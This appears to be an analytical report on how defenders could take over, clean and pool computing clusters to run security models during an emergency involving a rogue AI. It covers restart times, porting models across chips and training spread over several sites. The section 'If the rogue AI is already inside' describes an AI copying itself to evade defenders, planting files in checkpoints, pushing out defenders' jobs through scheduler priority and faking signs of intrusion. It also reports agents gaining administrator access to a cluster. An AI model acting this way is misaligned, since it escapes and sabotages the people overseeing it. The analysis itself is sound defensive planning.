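Displaced customers will face delays when they eventually restart their jobs, and so will defenders if they want to train a model. Several teams have measured these delays on clusters they knew well. *PHOENIX* (2026) tested a fairly small model on 64 servers. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed a job at Meta that trains a model to choose content for users. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), also by a team with many Meta engineers, broke down the time taken by a restart on one of the largest clusters anyone has described. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a figure for one step, reconnecting the GPUs to one another.

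| Source | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *PHOENIX* | 64 servers | 8.9 seconds to save, 150 seconds to restart |
| Ding and colleagues | 128 GPUs | 51 minutes to start from nothing |
| Lablup | 504 GPUs | 18 to 32 seconds to save, 33 minutes to reload |
| *FFTrainer* | 2,048 GPUs | Up to 1,000 seconds for network connections alone |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 98,000 GPUs | Up to 10 minutes to restart |

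Some smaller clusters start more slowly than the largest one. Meta's engineers put a lot of effort into fast restarts on the largest cluster because something failed there every 18 minutes. Using the company's own version of Nvidia's communication software, network connections took 17 seconds to start on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. With less suitable software, the same step can take 1,000 seconds on about 2,000 GPUs.

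Six of the 51 minutes in the 128-GPU job went to scheduling, 15 to setting up the training program and 30 to compiling, which means translating the model's code into instructions for the chips. In a test on 32 GPUs, Ding and colleagues cut compiling from 2,050 to 254 seconds, partly by making saved results easier to reuse. A team new to a cluster has no saved results there and would have to bring them from a similar cluster.

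### Erasing data and checking machines

A displaced customer may leave behind private files, passwords and model weights. Cutting the power clears a server's working memory, but its disks keep their contents. If the disks are encrypted, the operator can delete the key, which makes the data unreadable within seconds. Otherwise the operator has to overwrite the disks. A server with 30 terabytes of disk space that writes 10 gigabytes a second would need 50 minutes, but all the servers can do this at the same time.

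The customer may want that data back, so erasing it could do more harm than stopping the job. If defenders can work from memory and network storage, the operator could lock the encrypted disks and return them untouched.

The defenders also need to know that nobody has tampered with the machines. A routine check compares digital fingerprints of each server's operating system and firmware (the software built into its components) with those of known good copies. Software can do this for a whole cluster while the servers restart, but it only catches changes in the places it examines.

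A deeper investigation needs specialists and can take days. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors or silently corrupted data. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Those faults were accidental, whereas a rogue AI would be trying to hide.

### If the rogue AI is already inside

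OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July, so defenders have to consider that a rogue AI may already control part of the cluster they are taking over. In that case, several of the normal steps could help it:

- **Notice** gives it up to two minutes to copy itself elsewhere or hide.
- **Checkpoints** can preserve files it has planted, which would return when the customer restarts the job.
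- **Erasure** destroys the traces that analysts need in order to learn how it works.
- **Loading the defenders' model** may give it a copy of the weights.

The rogue AI could also use the scheduler to evict the defenders' jobs. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a malicious user could give their own jobs the highest priority and push out everyone else's. It recommends that administrators limit who can do this, but an intruder with administrator access could remove the limit.

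Engineers should first disconnect a suspect cluster from the outside network, without warning. They would then copy the memory and disks of some machines for analysis, stop the jobs, replace all passwords and keys, and reinstall everything from copies kept elsewhere. That could easily take a week, and malicious code in the firmware might survive it. Defenders who have a choice would do better to leave suspect clusters disconnected and start with ones that show no sign of intrusion. But the rogue AI could plant false signs of intrusion in clean clusters to keep defenders from using them.

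### Loading a terabyte thousands of times

At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model is one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), so a server that reads 10 gigabytes a second needs 100 seconds to load it.

The problem is that thousands of servers may need to read it from the same storage. If *n* servers each load a copy, the storage has to deliver *n* terabytes, so the loading time is the larger of two amounts:

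**Loading time = the larger of 100 seconds and (n × 1,000 gigabytes) ÷ the storage system's total speed.**

The Korean cluster's storage could deliver up to 700 gigabytes a second. During restarts, it averaged about 150, and requests spent more than half their time waiting in queues. The table applies both speeds to the terabyte model. The last column assumes that one server reads the model from storage and passes it to a second, then each passes it to another, and so on, with each transfer taking 100 seconds.

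| Copies | Storage at 700 GB/s | Storage at 150 GB/s | Copying from server to server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 100 | 2.4 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours | 18 minutes |
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 18.5 hours | 25 minutes |

If each copy of the model fills one eight-accelerator server, 10,000 copies would occupy 80,000 accelerators. Loading every copy from one storage system could take most of the first day, and longer if displaced jobs were saving their checkpoints to the same system. Copying the model from server to server avoids this bottleneck, because each server that has the model can send it to others.

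Real systems can complete a transfer in much less than 100 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes sending the weights of a trillion-weight model from 256 GPUs to 128 others in 1.3 seconds, using software that had planned every transfer in advance. Other software takes tens or hundreds of seconds for the same job. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the network could have carried 260 gigabytes of weights to each server in about 0.7 seconds, but the whole update took 15 to 18 seconds because the software also had to collect, convert and load the weights. Dividing the size of the weights by the network speed therefore gives a minimum time, and the actual time can be 20 times longer.

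The model still has to start after its weights arrive. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) timed models with 1 to 14 billion weights on servers that hadn't run them before. Starting took 57 to 85 seconds, and loading the weights accounted for 5% to 11% of that. For a model with 7 billion weights, loading them took 6.9 seconds and compiling took 24.4 seconds. Most of the remaining time was spent starting programs and measuring how much memory the model needed.

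Much of this work gives the same result on every server, so the team had one server do it and share the results, which cut the total to 11 to 21 seconds. They tested this on only two servers, with simulated shared memory. Loading would also take up much more of the total time for a terabyte model, which is over 30 times the size of the largest they tried. A running model can start answering a 1,000-token request in under a second, according to *InstantInfer* (2026).

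### Three cases compared

How long this takes depends mostly on how well the team knows the cluster. The estimates below are for a first large group of machines and exclude the time needed to get legal permission, port software to unfamiliar chips or get security accreditation.

| Step | Developer, own fleet | Cloud provider, known customer | Government team, unfamiliar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
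| Stop jobs | 1–10 minutes | 2 minutes–2 hours | 1 hour–1 day |
| Erase and check | Usually unnecessary | 30 minutes–4 hours | 4 hours–3 days |
| Network and access | Already set up | 10 minutes–8 hours | 1–5 days |
| Software and model | 5 minutes–2 hours | 1–12 hours | 1–7 days |
| Test and admit traffic | 5 minutes–1 hour | 30 minutes–6 hours | 12 hours–3 days |
| **Total** | **10 minutes–3 hours** | **2–32 hours** | **3 days–3 weeks** |

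**A developer reassigning its own fleet** can skip much of the sequence. Its engineers already have access, the software already runs on those machines, and the weights are probably in nearby storage. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Laguna developer's system can start new copies of a model in seconds. When ChatGPT ran short of capacity in July, OpenAI restored service about 20 minutes after engineers began adding and moving machines. If the developer already serves the model that defenders want, it can give their requests priority without clearing any machines.

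**A cloud provider moving a known customer** onto reclaimed machines must still erase data and check the machines to keep that customer separate from the previous one. The incoming customer already has an account and a working disk image, which saves a lot of time, but it may never have used that site's storage or network at full scale.

The closest real example, Anthropic's move into SpaceX's Colossus 1, was much slower than the table suggests. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would get the site's more than 220,000 GPUs "within the month". SpaceX's stock market filing described capacity as still ramping up in May and June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The handover was this slow even though SpaceX's own work didn't fill the site. Elon Musk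 said that training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

Nobody has published the date the first machines were ready. Epoch AI assumes June 1, based on the announcement. The companies were also moving a whole site on a commercial schedule, so defenders who urgently needed a few thousand machines could probably get them much sooner. Still, this handover took weeks, which is a reason to doubt that defenders could take over a whole site of that size within a day or two.

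**A government team entering an unfamiliar cluster** has to learn how the storage, network and scheduler work during the emergency. Even specialists had trouble with the Korean cluster, which five organizations ran together. Only 13 of 104 training sessions started by hand got as far as training. Once, servers competing to read the same data delayed the start by more than eight hours. Another time, engineers replaced some hardware but hadn't renewed the GPU licenses, which kept machines out of use for hours.

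One storage problem appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, so tests on two to four servers had missed it. A government team that gets its model running on a few servers on the first day might still be days from using the whole cluster. It would save the most time by asking the owner's engineers to run the work, which would make this case much more like the second one.

**Security accreditation** can take longer than all the technical steps together. US agencies normally have to authorize a computer system before it handles government data. Assessors examine its security controls, and a senior official accepts the remaining risk in writing. This commonly takes months, and for classified work the building and staff need approval too. An official could sign a temporary waiver within hours, but would be trusting machines that nobody had examined properly while a rogue AI might be looking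 for weaknesses in them. Using the new machines only to scan public code would avoid most of the delay.

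## Running the same defensive software on different chips and clouds

A cluster can be free, clean and lawfully available but still unable to run the defenders' model. In the formula for applied compute, k is the share of free machines that can run the software, and e is the efficiency that remains after moving the software to them. Both depend on how much the new machines differ from the ones the model already runs on.

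### Why accelerators aren't interchangeable

Memory is the easiest difference to check. The table shows how many chips of each kind are needed just to hold a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, based on the manufacturers' memory sizes. The shares are calculated from the sum of Epoch AI's estimates of computing power sold from 2022 to about October 2025, using 1.4 million Amazon Trainium2 chips instead of 2.5 million because of a correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

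| Chips | Share of stock | Memory per chip | Chips to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 37% | 180–288 GB | 4–6 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200 and variants) | 27% | 80–141 GB | 8–13 |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | 2% | 40–80 GB | 13–25 |
| Google TPU v5p, v6e and v7 | 15% | 32–192 GB | 6–32 |
| Google TPU v4 and v5e | 3% | 16–32 GB | 32–63 |
| Amazon Trainium | 7% | 32–96 GB | 11–32 |
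| AMD Instinct | 6% | 128–288 GB | 4–8 |
| Huawei Ascend | 4% | 64–128 GB | 8–16 |

A running model also needs memory for each conversation, so actual memory use is higher. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so this model would need two servers. It could fit on one if the developer stored each weight in half a byte, as Kimi K2.6 does.

The A100, the v4 and v5e TPUs and Amazon's first Trainium are a poor fit for a frontier model. Such a model would need more than 60 v5e chips, which would spend much of their time exchanging data. The A100 also can't calculate in the 8-bit floating-point formats that many recent models use, so engineers would have to convert the weights. These chips could still run smaller models that filter logs or sort findings. They made up only about 6% of the stock in October 2025. The stock has roughly tripled since then, so they are probably about 2% of it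 now.

Number formats differ among newer chips too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says common formats have shrunk from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, and that halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. A model tuned for 4-bit arithmetic on a Blackwell chip loses that speedup on an H100, which has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

The networks that connect AI chips have different layouts. Nvidia's newest racks connect 72 chips through switches, so every chip can reach every other equally fast. TPUs connect directly to their neighbors in a grid, so data for a distant chip passes through several others. A way of dividing a model among chips that works well on one network may be slow on the other.

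Kernels take the most work to adapt to a different chip. These are short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and engineers tune them to a particular chip's memory and timing. *MaxKernel* (2026) lists separate languages for writing them, including CUDA and Triton for GPUs, Pallas for TPUs and NKI for Trainium. One company's chips can also differ a lot between generations. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, developers had to restructure kernels written for Ampere chips to use the new features of Hopper chips.

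### Moving one model from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs

Suppose a developer runs a security model on Nvidia GPUs, and Google offers it 10,000 TPUs. The model doesn't need retraining, but engineers have to deal with each part of the software around it.

| Part | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Same numbers, divided differently among chips and perhaps converted to another format |
| Prompts, and the tools that agents use | Unchanged |
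| Code describing the model | Mostly unchanged if its programming framework supports both chips, otherwise rewritten |
| Plan for dividing the model among chips | Redone |
| Kernels | Replaced with Google's versions or rewritten |
| Program that groups and schedules requests | Adapted or replaced |
| Accuracy, speed and safeguards | Tested again |

Engineers then compile the result for the TPU. The same steps apply to Trainium, with Amazon's compiler and kernels.

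daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a summary of a news report, says that code written in PyTorch, a popular framework, moves to the newest Trainium with a one-line change. This may well be true of the code that describes the model. It doesn't mean that hand-tuned kernels will move as easily, or that the model will run fast.

### Porting time, speed and errors

*Triton for MTIA* (2026) gives one of the few detailed counts published, covering 16 kernels that Meta's engineers moved from GPUs to MTIA, the company's own chip. Eleven worked without changes and ran fast enough for their purpose. The other five needed anything from minor edits to a redesign for the new chip. One of them gave results outside the allowed error because the two chips handle mixed number formats differently. Some kernels also read values that the MTIA software had left unset, which caused various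 numeric errors. This was a favorable case because the engineers had written all 16 in Triton, a language both chips support.

Writing a tuned kernel by hand for a new platform takes an expert two to eight weeks, according to *KernelEvolve*. Ten experts each writing one kernel would therefore finish none in the first week of an emergency, and might not finish in the first month. A single missing operation can also prevent a whole model from running on a chip. When Meta ran the data preparation for one model on separate ordinary servers, the 99th-percentile delay rose from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Language models should be easier to port because they need far fewer kinds of operation than Meta's advertising models, which use over 200 such preparation steps.

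AI agents have made this work much faster. Meta's system cut development from weeks to hours and wrote correct kernels for all 480 combinations of 160 standard operations and three kinds of chip. It could write kernels for MTIA, a chip the models' training data doesn't cover, because engineers had given it a library of facts about the chip.

Agents do much worse without that preparation. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) reports that models' accuracy collapses on chips whose programming language they have rarely seen. Chun's agents worked on one such chip, made by FuriosaAI, and wrote their own guide to it by reading its documentation and running small tests. They spent 12 days tuning three kernels for a 12-billion-weight model on a shared device.

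The final kernels ran 9.3 times as fast as the official ones and took at most 1.25 times as long as moving the weights alone would. The official software therefore reached only about a tenth of the speed that the chip's memory allowed. Defenders who had freed a whole cluster would have far more devices to test on, so their agents could tune many kernels at once.

A new port to a TPU would probably lose less speed because TPU software is more mature. The agents in *MaxKernel* made a set of standard TPU workloads 1.62 times as fast on average, so the original code ran at about 62% of the final speed.

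These results are for kernels, and a whole model may do worse. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and Mars, 2026) points out that developers of such tools mostly test kernels in isolation on random numbers, and that people must then fit the code back into the model by hand.

Defenders might also distrust the agents. If the rogue AI is a copy of a leading coding model, they may not want another copy writing the lowest layer of their software. They could compare each new kernel's output with a trusted version's. This would catch most accidental errors but would be much less likely to catch a deliberate flaw that appears only with particular inputs.

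### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

One model can run on several chip families at large scale. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and sells it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium, so a leading model doesn't need Nvidia's chips.

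Keeping the versions equivalent is harder. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains Anthropic's diagnosis.

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). This figure, the best known from the episode, doesn't measure the error rate for moving between chips, because the fault had little to do with chips.

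The other two faults arose on TPUs. On August 25, a wrong setting began making some servers occasionally choose very unlikely tokens, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third fault was in the TPU compiler. Claude calculated the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits because the TPU's circuits work in that format. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. When they removed it in August, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before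 it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic stopped using the shortcut and accepted a small loss of speed.

The company's tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2025). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models 18 days after the TPU faults began, on September 12.

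Anthropic already had engineers and tests for each platform. A team porting a model during an emergency would have fewer of both, so it should expect some faults to last for weeks. It could still use the new machines for work that people check anyway, such as scanning code, where a corrupted answer mostly wastes a reviewer's time. Agents with administrator passwords should stay on familiar chips, because one wrong character in a command can delete the wrong files.

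### Identical chips in a different cloud

Suppose a security team runs its scanner on H100s at Amazon, then gets the same number of H100s at Google. The scanner's GPU kernels should work there, but the team still has to change much of the setup around them.

To move the scanner from Amazon's cloud to Google's, someone has to create new accounts and permissions, because its permission to read its data is an entry in Amazon's identity system. A new account usually also has a low limit on how many GPUs it can start, and Google would have to raise it. The data is in Amazon's storage, and the scanner may use commands that Google's storage doesn't accept. If Slurm schedules the jobs at Amazon and Kubernetes schedules them at Google, the team has to rewrite its launch scripts. The two companies also use different network hardware between servers, which can slow a model that is too big for one server.

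Engineers who know both clouds could probably make these changes within a day, especially if they had already packaged the scanner with the software it depends on. Getting permission could take longer, because a hospital's approval to process patient records at Amazon may not cover Google, and some commercial software licenses cover only certain machines.

### Weights on a rival's machines

A developer may not want its weights on the new machines, because whoever runs a data center controls the hardware. If a competitor runs it, the competitor's staff could try to copy the weights or learn how the model works. Encryption protects weights in storage. Some newer chips can also encrypt them in memory while the model runs, but the developer then has to trust the chip's design and the site's physical security.

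Developers do accept this risk when they need the capacity. Anthropic runs Claude at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, and Google and Microsoft sell Claude alongside their own models. But these companies had time to negotiate security terms. In an emergency, developers could agree fastest to use sites where they already have such terms. Elsewhere, a developer might insist that only its own staff have access to the servers, which would limit how many sites it could add in a week.

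Open-weight models avoid the problem. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Defenders could put such a model on machines that developers of closed models won't use, and save the stronger models for the hardest work. But the rogue AI could also download it and look for its weaknesses.

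### How much of the stock could run the software

The ranges below are judgments based on which developers use which machines and how long porting takes. They are shares of all running AI compute, including machines that defenders can't legally reach or that nobody will release. "At once" means within about a day, using software that already works on that kind of machine.

| | At once | After a month |
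|---|---|---|
| One particular closed model | 7–15% | 25–60% |
| Several models, each where it runs best | 20–50% | 60–85% |
| Speed on newly ported chips, compared with well-tuned software | 10–60% | 50–90% |

The first row starts from the share of running compute that Anthropic or OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In the second row, 20% applies if only those two take part, and 50% applies if all five leading developers run their own models on the machines they already use.

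The sites limit the one-month figures more than the chips do. Hopper, Blackwell, Trainium2 and the newer TPUs made up about 84% of the stock in October 2025, and at least one leading model already runs on each of these families. The low figure of 60% allows for developers refusing some sites and for ports that take longer than a month. Outsiders would struggle to narrow the range because developers often don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database gives the training chips for only 38% of notable closed models.

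Operators would probably release the leading developers' research clusters first, and these are much better suited than average. Each developer's own model already runs on similar machines, so k could be above 80% for these clusters on the first day. k would be much lower for machines that choose advertisements, some of which use chips like MTIA that few outside developers have programmed.

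## Joining distant data centers into one computation

Defenders who gain machines at many sites can spread work that splits into independent parts across them with little loss of efficiency. They need special methods to train one large model across those sites, because ordinary training requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds.

### Sharing inference among sites

To split code scanning across fifty sites, defenders mainly need one shared list of packages and a coordinator. If a site doesn't respond within a time limit, the coordinator gives its packages to another site.

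The amount of text is also small. At the cautious rate used earlier, a million H100-equivalents would generate 60 million tokens a second, or about 2 gigabits of text. Even if the models take in ten times as much text as they produce, all the sites together would need about 20 gigabits a second. One network port on a modern AI server can carry 400 gigabits a second. Searching large network logs is an exception, because the logs themselves may also have to move between sites.

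Each copy of the model should stay at one site. Each new token requires a pass through the whole model, so splitting a copy between sites 1,000 kilometers apart would add at least 10 milliseconds per token. The Blackwell rack in the earlier example took one to three milliseconds per token, so the split would make each answer take several times as long.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

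In ordinary data-parallel training, all the machines combine their corrections to the weights, called gradients, before each new step. Two sites that each hold a full copy of a model would have to average their gradients every time. If they stopped exchanging gradients, the developer would end up with two different models, each trained on half the data.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compare the speeds of the links that could carry these exchanges. Accelerators inside a server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in one cluster exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers.

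Data centers training a model with a trillion weights must send a trillion corrections each time they exchange updates. At two bytes each, that is 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second. If each step takes 10 seconds to calculate and the sites exchange updates after every step, the accelerators spend 62% of their time waiting. If the sites exchange updates only every 500 steps, the accelerators wait 16 seconds after 5,000 seconds of work, or about 0.3% of the time.

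| Link speed | Time for one exchange | Waiting, every step | Waiting, every 500 steps | Waiting, every 500 steps at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit/s | 16 seconds | 62% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 100 gigabits/s | 2.7 minutes | 94% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 5 gigabits/s | 53 minutes | 99.7% | 39% | 14% |
| 1 gigabit/s | 4.4 hours | 99.9% | 76% | 44% |

This calculation leaves out several things:

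- **Overlap.** Sites can keep training while the data travels, which can hide most of the waiting time.
- **More sites.** Averaging among several sites can take more than one transfer. A common method passes the data around a ring, and each participant sends about twice the size of the gradient.
- **Distance.** Light in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, so even 4,800 kilometers adds only 24 milliseconds. For one large transfer, distance matters far less than the link's capacity.
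- **Other traffic.** A shared link rarely delivers its full rated speed.
- **Late arrivals.** A site that joins late or recovers from a failure needs more than the weights. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per weight for the full training state, which includes the optimizer's records of past corrections. For a trillion weights that is 128 terabits, or about seven hours at 5 gigabits a second.

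### How low-communication training works

The best-known method for training over slow links is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and receives its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarizes everything it learned in that round.
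4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to the starting weights, along with some momentum, which continues part of the movement from earlier rounds.
6. All the sites now have identical weights again and start the next round.

For example, suppose one weight starts at 1.00. After 500 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. It fell by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so without momentum both sites set the weight to 0.92.

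This isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because each site calculates its later corrections without the corrections made at the other sites. It still worked well in early tests. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that eight groups of machines matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

In the original method, a large burst of data still crossed the network at the end of each round. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into parts and synchronized them in turn. They also let sites keep training during the transfer and shrank each transmitted number to 4 bits. In their simulations, models with 1 to 100 billion weights needed links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second to keep the chips calculating 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300. The largest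 model they actually trained had 4 billion weights.

SparseLoCo sends even less. It divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This shrinks each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site saves what it didn't send and adds it to the next round, so small corrections can build up until they are large enough to send.

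### The largest experiments

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model from 2024, was an early test on real internet links. Runs in 2026 were larger or used much weaker machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-weight model. TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports that more than 70 participants took part. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google test in four US regions.

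Avraham and colleagues, and Cruz in *Orion-100B*, split the model itself among participants, giving each a few layers. This lets a consumer GPU take part without holding the whole model, but the participants have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Machines | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 8 B200s per participant, over the internet | Calculating 94.5% of the time |
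| Google's test | 12 billion | Not given | Four US regions, 2–5 gigabits/s | Over 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronization |
| Pluralis-8B (*Agora*) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, over the internet | 63% of a central cluster's efficiency |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s in five US data centers, about 1 gigabit/s | About 65% of a data center's speed |

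The Covenant-72B figure comes from BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), which reports rounds of about 20 minutes of calculation and 70 seconds of communication. The Orion figure seems to count only the training phases. Each lasted 100 minutes on average, followed by 22 minutes of synchronization, so the overall speed was probably closer to 53%. Orion was also a two-day test of the system and didn't produce a finished model.

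Loss of quality is harder to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored lower, at 80.6% against 84.3%. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and used different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of spreading out the training. In Google's better-controlled comparison, models averaged 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with ordinary training.

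Results are worse in some other tests. 0G, a company that works on decentralized AI, reports that its DiLoCoX method trained a 107-billion-weight model 357 times as fast as ordinary training over a simulated 1-gigabit link. But the model's prediction error was 7.7% higher, and the test lasted only 4,000 steps.

The penalty also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one group of machines to eight reduced model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Eight equal sites would then do the work of about five, still a large gain if no single site is big enough.

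These runs were all far smaller than frontier training runs. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. That is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. The published results suggest the method would work at larger scale, but it would be risky for defenders to try a thousandfold increase for the first time during an emergency.

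### Private links between campuses

Large companies can avoid much of this difficulty by building better networks. Kryś, Sharma and Egan list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centers. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

Microsoft has connected data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that also reaches the company's older AI supercomputers, and reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as supporting one job together but gives no measured training speed. AIgazine reports that in an Nvidia test on a 340-billion-weight model,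 two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart kept over 96% of a single site's speed.

Smaller customers can now rent something similar over shorter distances. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of fiber. The link carries 136 terabits a second, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), published by WEKA, which supplies the storage. At that speed, our 16-terabit exchange would take about 0.12 seconds, so the two sites could train a trillion-weight model in the ordinary way.

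Epoch AI designed a much larger hypothetical network, with 23 sites along a 4,800-kilometer route. The sites would train a 72-trillion-weight model together, exchanging data every five seconds. Each link would have to carry 6,000 terabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, so money isn't the main obstacle. A company still needs permits, fiber and matching equipment before it can start.

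### Joining sites during an emergency

Defenders who pool sites from different owners would have to use existing links. Judging by Google's test, data centers can often get 2 to 5 gigabits a second from these. At 5 gigabits a second, each 16-terabit exchange would take nearly an hour, so the sites would need DiLoCo or a similar method.

Connecting the sites' networks would also be difficult. *ScaleAcross* (2026) points out that the fast networking inside AI clusters doesn't naturally extend over long distances, and that separate sites need a common way to find services and enforce access rules. In a small three-site test, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) used a central relay to get around firewall restrictions. The Covenant participants exchanged updates through ordinary cloud storage, so they didn't need direct connections to one another. Defenders could probably set up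 similar shared storage within a day, but a rogue AI that broke into it could interfere with every site's updates.

Moving data can also cost more than renting the machines, according to tests across several continents cited in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026). A cloud company could waive its transfer fees in an emergency, but that wouldn't make the links faster.

Defenders should sometimes run a job at one site instead of spreading it across several. In *GeoTrain* (2026), planning software searched for the fastest way to divide a training job among three simulated sites. When the links were slow, it put the whole job on one site. The result shows that adding machines at other sites can slow down an ordinary training job, although the software wasn't choosing among low-communication methods.

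### Slow sites and different chips

The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the others at the end of each round, so one failed site can stop the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this requirement. Each group of machines trains at its own pace, while a separate program collects parts of the model from whichever groups are ready. The program waits briefly for slower groups, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. A group that was offline can fetch the current training state from another group and continue.

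The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training. With ordinary training, it spent 58% if it could drop broken machines and continue, and 27% if it couldn't.

Skipping the short wait lowers quality. In a test with four groups on one generation of TPU and four on another, the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest before the team added further delays. Waiting for every group left chips idle 16% of the time. Merging as soon as one group was ready removed the idle time, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. With the short wait, the score was 37.0% and the chips stayed busy.

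This could help defenders use machines that are idle only at night. In another test, the team started with four groups and temporarily increased the number to 16, to simulate extra capacity that comes and goes with the time of day. Training took 62% as long, with no clear loss of quality.

These tests used Google's own chips and software. A run that combined TPUs with Nvidia GPUs would need two versions of the training program that train the model in nearly the same way. DiLoCo makes this easier because the sites exchange weights only occasionally and don't have to run the same low-level code. But engineers would still have to port the program first, and small errors on one kind of chip could spread to every site when the sites' weights are averaged.

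Machines with slow connections could join too. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which some participants each hold a whole model while groups of smaller machines split one between them, but tests it only up to a billion weights. A large data center has little need to split a model with other sites, because the training state of a trillion-weight model fits in the memory of about 80 B200s, not counting working space, and many sites have thousands.

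### Untrusted participants

A malicious site can send updates that damage the model. In June 2025, an earlier open training run by Cruz's team collapsed almost immediately because of both overload and attacks.

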